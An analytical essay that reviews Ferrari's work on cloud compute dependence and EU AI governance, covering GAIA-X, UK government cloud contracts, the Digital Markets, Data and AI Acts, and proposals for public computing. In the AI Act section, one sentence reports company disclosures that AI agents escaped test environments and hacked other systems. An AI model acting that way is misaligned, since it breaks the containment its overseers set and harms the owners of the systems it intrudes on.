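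The parts shortages hold back builders almost everywhere, so they mainly show that AI depends on physical goods. Grid delays are better evidence that it depends on location. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the agency expects that some will never be built. Demand is already very concentrated in some places. Tubaro cites the same agency's figures, in which data centres account for around 20% of metered electricity use in Ireland and 25% in Virginia.

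The best defence of Ferrari's claim is that a user can rent compute from far away even when the compute itself can't move. DALL-E mini's developers, for example, trained the model on chips that Google lent them through a research programme, and the finished service passed each request to chips in Google's data centres. Someone who asked for a picture of Winnie the Pooh as a golden Buddha didn't need to know where those data centres were, and the picture didn't have to be shipped the way Carnegie's steel did.

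That important difference from most physical goods supports a narrower version of the claim. People can use AI almost anywhere with a good connection, but companies can build large amounts of compute in only a limited number of places. Some users are also tied to a place, such as those who handle secret military data.

The narrower version also fits the rest of the theory better. If power comes from controlling what others need, a company gains power by holding a large grid connection in a crowded region, just as it does by holding scarce chips. A cloud company that already has such a connection can charge more while its competitors wait. Companies other than Amazon, Google and Microsoft can also gain this advantage. Nscale, the London company with capacity in West Virginia, won its contract with Anthropic by offering compute when laboratories were short of it. For a company like that, having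 the right site may matter more than a full range of cloud services.

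## What the framework implies for governments

Governments rent compute too, and Ferrari asks how this affects their ability to govern AI. He starts with four roles that the geographer Rory Horner identified for states in production networks. A state is a regulator when it limits what firms may do, and a facilitator when it attracts or supports them, as Ireland does with low corporate taxes. It is a producer when it owns firms, and a buyer when it purchases what others make.

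Most states play several of these roles at once. Ferrari adds that in AI the roles conflict. He studied the European Union in 2022, before either of the laws he examined had taken effect. As he acknowledges, he could therefore show how AI production constrains states, but not how well the new rules would work. His article *State roles in platform governance* (2023) repeats the argument and treats such conflicts as a normal part of relations between states and technology companies.

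### Promoting AI while regulating it

In 2018 the European Commission planned to spend at least €1 billion of EU money a year on AI from 2021, and to raise total public and private investment gradually to €20 billion a year. Ferrari argues that as long as a few companies own the compute, some of this money will reach them as rent. A grant to a Spanish start-up, for example, may help to pay its bill for Amazon's cloud services. When that happens, the EU strengthens the companies that its competition rules are supposed to restrain.

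This follows from computational envelopment only if the money is spent on compute. In 2019, about half of the EU's AI investment paid for employees and academic staff, and somewhat more than a quarter paid for computers and software. Ferrari says he can't tell how much of the investment went to the cloud companies, but these proportions suggest their share was fairly small. That share is probably larger now, because training a competitive model takes far more compute than it did in 2019.

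A government that subsidises a company can still legally regulate it, but Ferrari doubts how much regulation can achieve. Kean Birch, who studies rents, argues that rentier relations develop over years or decades, and Ferrari infers that governments will struggle to undo them afterwards.

Governments also face a simpler political conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, said in 2022 that regulation should also help support investment. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. This is good evidence that promoting an industry can weaken its regulation. But a government might do the same for carmakers, so it is little evidence that the ownership of compute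 causes the problem.

### Buying what the state does not make

The other conflict is between producing and buying. A public body that "produces" AI with rented cloud tools has to buy more of them as it produces more. Ferrari argues that the EU would have to own and control computing resources to be a producer in Horner's sense. The Commission owns no companies. Some member states hold shares in cloud providers, but those providers are small. Germany held 31.9% of Deutsche Telekom, which had about 2% of the European cloud market in 2020.

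Ferrari's main example is GAIA-X, a project that the French and German economics ministries started in 2019. Politicians hoped it would reduce Europe's dependence on American and Chinese cloud providers. By 2022 its mission statement ruled out building data centres, and the project aimed only to connect existing providers through shared software. Amazon and Microsoft had joined after publicly criticising the plan, and Alibaba and Huawei had sponsored its 2021 summit.

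Ferrari mainly blames lobbying, though he also mentions bureaucracy and infighting. He doesn't show that GAIA-X would have built data centres if the large companies had stayed out. There is better evidence that their presence damaged the project in other ways. Scaleway, a French cloud provider, left because of foreign interference, according to Sophie Bloemen's chapter in the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Time to Build a European Digital Ecosystem* (2024).

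Ferrari's thesis uses Britain as an example of the state as a customer, but its main figure is doubtful. He writes that the UK government awarded Amazon's cloud division 36 contracts worth £660 million between 2015 and 2019. He took this from The Register's *UK taxman spent six times more with AWS last year* (2019), which reported on research for the GMB trade union. GMB's own press release, *Amazon's public sector millions revealed*, gives the same total for Amazon as a whole. Days later, *Amazon awarded £460m in public sector contracts since 2015* (Whitehead, 2019) reported 39 contracts worth £460 million, using figures from the same data firm, Tussell. Of that, £400 million was for an online marketplace where councils could buy goods. Although the totals differ, much of the £660 million was probably not for cloud computing.

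A more useful figure, also from The Register, is the £45.5 million that central government spent on Amazon's cloud in one year. The tax authority, HMRC, paid £11 million of that, more than six times what it received from the cloud division in corporation tax. HMRC had switched to Amazon in 2017 from a small British provider, DataCentred, which later went bust. Amazon replied that departments were saving 40 to 60% by using its services.

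HMRC's cloud contracts have grown much larger. In 2020 it signed a two-year deal worth £41 million. In December 2023 it began a three-year contract with Amazon worth £350 million, one of three government contracts totalling £894 million that started on the same day, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS secures £894m in cloud spend across three contracts with UK government*. HMRC's contract comes to about £117 million a year if it spends the full amount. A department can also rely on Amazon without having a contract with it because, as Tussell points out, Amazon's cloud supports the services of some of the government's biggest technology suppliers.

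Much of this was ordinary hosting, including parts of the benefits system, so it shows dependence on the cloud more than on AI. That dependence was also partly a choice, because the British government adopted a policy of preferring public cloud services in 2013.

### What EU law reaches

The Digital Markets Act sets rules for "gatekeepers", very large companies that other businesses need to reach their customers. The Commission names them in advance and doesn't have to prove past abuse. The usual tests include a company's size and whether a service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act covers cloud computing, and Ferrari expected Amazon, Google and Microsoft to qualify as gatekeepers.

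In 2023 the European Commission named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act for services such as Amazon's marketplace, Google Search and Windows, but not for their clouds. The Act identifies gatekeepers partly by counting monthly users, which makes sense for a search engine but much less for a service whose customers are mostly businesses. In November 2025 the Commission began to investigate whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should be covered anyway, and whether the Act's rules suit cloud computing at all. It hoped to decide on the two companies within about a year, and a company then has six months to comply, so new duties would be unlikely to apply before 2027. Microsoft had supported the Act when the Commission proposed it, while Google and Amazon complained that it targeted them.

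The Data Act deals more directly with lock-in. Since September 2025 it has required cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor, and from January 2027 providers may not charge for the move. The imaginary marketing agency that built its model with Amazon's tools would avoid the exit fee but would still have to replace the tools.

The AI Act mainly regulates what AI systems do. It bans a few uses, sets strict duties for high-risk ones and requires that users be told when they are talking to a chatbot, but it exempts purely military systems. During the negotiations, French and German representatives suggested exempting the developers of foundation models. Ferrari, in *The age of digital democracy* (2024), objected that smaller firms building on those models would then carry the burden of complying. The final Act covers the developers.

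Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

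The AI Act uses compute only as a measure, presuming that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. It does not affect who owns the computers. The Data Act reduces the owners' power by making it easier for customers to leave, and the Digital Markets Act could do the same, but neither law creates alternative providers.

### Computing as a public service

Ferrari's later work tries to supply that alternative. *The age of digital democracy* proposes treating AI infrastructure as a public utility, like water or electricity. This need not mean nationalisation, because a utility can have private owners. Ferrari gives three reasons. First, data centres cost so much, and early entrants have such an advantage, that fair competition is impossible. Second, rules for the infrastructure could extend to everyone who uses it, for example by requiring fair pay for data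 workers. Third, public money supported much of the research behind products such as ChatGPT, but the public receives little of the profit. Later that year, *The infrastructural state* (Ferrari, 2024) gave that name to a state that takes responsibility for large-scale computing as well as regulating problems such as deepfakes.

The argument from fixed costs is weaker for AI than for electricity. Laying a second set of power cables down every street would be wasteful, but data centres owned by different companies can easily compete for the same customer. The argument from public research shows that the public deserves a return, which a government could also collect through taxes or royalties.

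The EU already has some public computing at its "AI factories", supercomputing centres that start-ups and researchers can use. In the 2026 slides *The Governance of Transformers*, Ferrari counts about 25,000 graphics processors at 15 of these centres, compared with more than a million at OpenAI. Larger "gigafactories" are planned, but even one with 100,000 processors would have less than a tenth of OpenAI's total.

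Private investors will pay for most of each gigafactory. According to Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?*, the EU will contribute at most 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, and participating states must at least match this. Private partners pay the rest and all the running costs. If the states contribute only the minimum, private partners will provide at least 66% of the capital. Access depends on how much each party contributes, so companies would also get most of the capacity. Ferrari warns that partners in such mixed projects expect profits and limit public control. He thinks full public ownership would give the most control but risks becoming a planned economy. The thesis had already warned that state ownership was no "magic bullet", since a state can exclude people too.

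Public computing would reduce dependence on cloud companies much more than dependence on chip designers. A public site that owns its Nvidia chips can decide who uses them and doesn't face rent increases. But its programmers still rely on Nvidia's software, CUDA, and the site will need Nvidia again when it replaces the chips. The EU has no processor technology of its own in the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, and Ferrari describes large-scale computing as a large-scale subsidy for Nvidia. The United States could also restrict chip exports.

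Ferrari, José van Dijck and Antal van den Bosch try to deal with this in a chapter of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung volume. They propose "conditional computing", or attaching conditions to public spending on AI, including some on suppliers. Their model is LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that runs on hydropower and uses chips from AMD, whose software is open source.

Businesses that use public computers would face other conditions. They might have to protect personal data, avoid discrimination, limit their environmental impact and share the benefits, for instance by offering affordable access to what they build or by contributing to public research. The authors also want terms on commercial partnerships because Mistral, a French AI company, ran early experiments on Leonardo, a public EU supercomputer, then trained its model on Nvidia chips rented from the American company CoreWeave.

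The conditions on suppliers would be hard to impose. AMD, which supplies LUMI's chips, is American too, as the authors acknowledge, so using it gives the EU a second supplier but doesn't end its dependence on American companies. The €2.1 billion the EU set aside for AI factories is only about a quarter of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, though the authors describe the EU as a major buyer with considerable market power. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell them to less demanding buyers. The EU has more influence over start-ups, which have few other sources of cheap compute, but if it asks too much of them, the next start-up like Mistral may leave sooner.

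Nobody knows whether public computing returns more than it costs. MareNostrum 5, in Barcelona, cost €202 million, but Ferrari points out that the EU has no framework for checking whether its AI investments benefit society, and he calls for a benchmark. The AI Now Institute warned in 2024 that without a clear public-interest vision, Europe might spend its money in contradictory or insufficient ways. The EU will hold its stake in a gigafactory for at least five years, by which time many of the chips may be out of date. If Amazon's claim about savings is even roughly right, a public site will find it hard to compete on price, so governments would have to justify it on the grounds that it serves people the market neglects.

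In one EU competition, for example, four start-ups shared €1 million and eight million hours of processor time on public supercomputers. One was working on machine translation for Baltic and Slavic languages, some of which have few speakers and so may not interest a large company.

### Relying on competition instead

The main alternative is to spend less on computers and more on enforcing the law. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that only the most advanced models are concentrated in a few companies, and that the rest of the technology is more fragmented. Competition could make AI a cheap commodity and spread private power more widely, though CERRE doesn't think this is guaranteed. It advises the EU not to imitate the "digital empires". A chapter on enforcement in the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung volume argues that the EU could greatly reduce many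 of its digital problems with laws it already has, if the responsible departments worked together.

Ferrari replies that rents are hard to undo. He also argues that regulators struggle to define the market in which these companies operate, which gives lobbyists plenty to dispute, and he thinks fair competition in cloud infrastructure is impossible. The claim about competition now looks too strong, since the three companies' combined market share has slipped slightly. But the new competitors needed huge amounts of capital, so their success doesn't show that a small European provider could do the same.

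The two positions overlap. Ferrari and his colleagues present conditional computing as a complement to competition policy. Saari, who argues for competition policy in the same volume, also wants public support for alternative infrastructure providers, but warns against putting public money into a market that the large companies already control. Starting with enforcement of competition law is cheaper, and if it fails, the government isn't left with an obsolete data centre.

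### From sovereignty to leverage

Some of Ferrari's recent proposals would apply whoever owns the computers. *Observe, inspect, modify* (Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch, 2025) sets out three conditions for governing generative AI. "Industrial observability" means being able to see how the companies behind a system depend on one another. "Public inspectability" means that people outside the company can examine the system, and "technical modifiability" means that it can be changed. The first is closest to the thesis, because a regulator needs to see who supplies the compute to judge who has power. Meeting all three conditions would make a system easier to govern, but the same companies could still own the infrastructure.

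Ferrari has also moved further from treating governance as mainly a matter of writing rules. A 2026 paper with Joanne Kuai introduces a collection of articles on generative AI that covers labour struggles and the power of institutions as well as regulation. The paper's title describes a move "from regulatory design to institutional reordering".

According to the Weizenbaum Institute, Ferrari thinks discussions of digital sovereignty usually treat dependence as something to repair after it has developed. In his current work on digital leverage, he instead asks how companies and states create the dependencies that others later try to escape. He answered part of this question in his thesis, which describes how cloud companies attract and keep customers.

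The framework suggests that the EU should look for something other countries need from it, as well as reduce its own dependence on them. The Netherlands already supplies one such thing, ASML's chipmaking machines. The Dutch government has restricted exports of these machines to China, partly under pressure from the United States. So a European country can have leverage over AI production without owning much compute, but a more powerful ally may influence how it uses that leverage.
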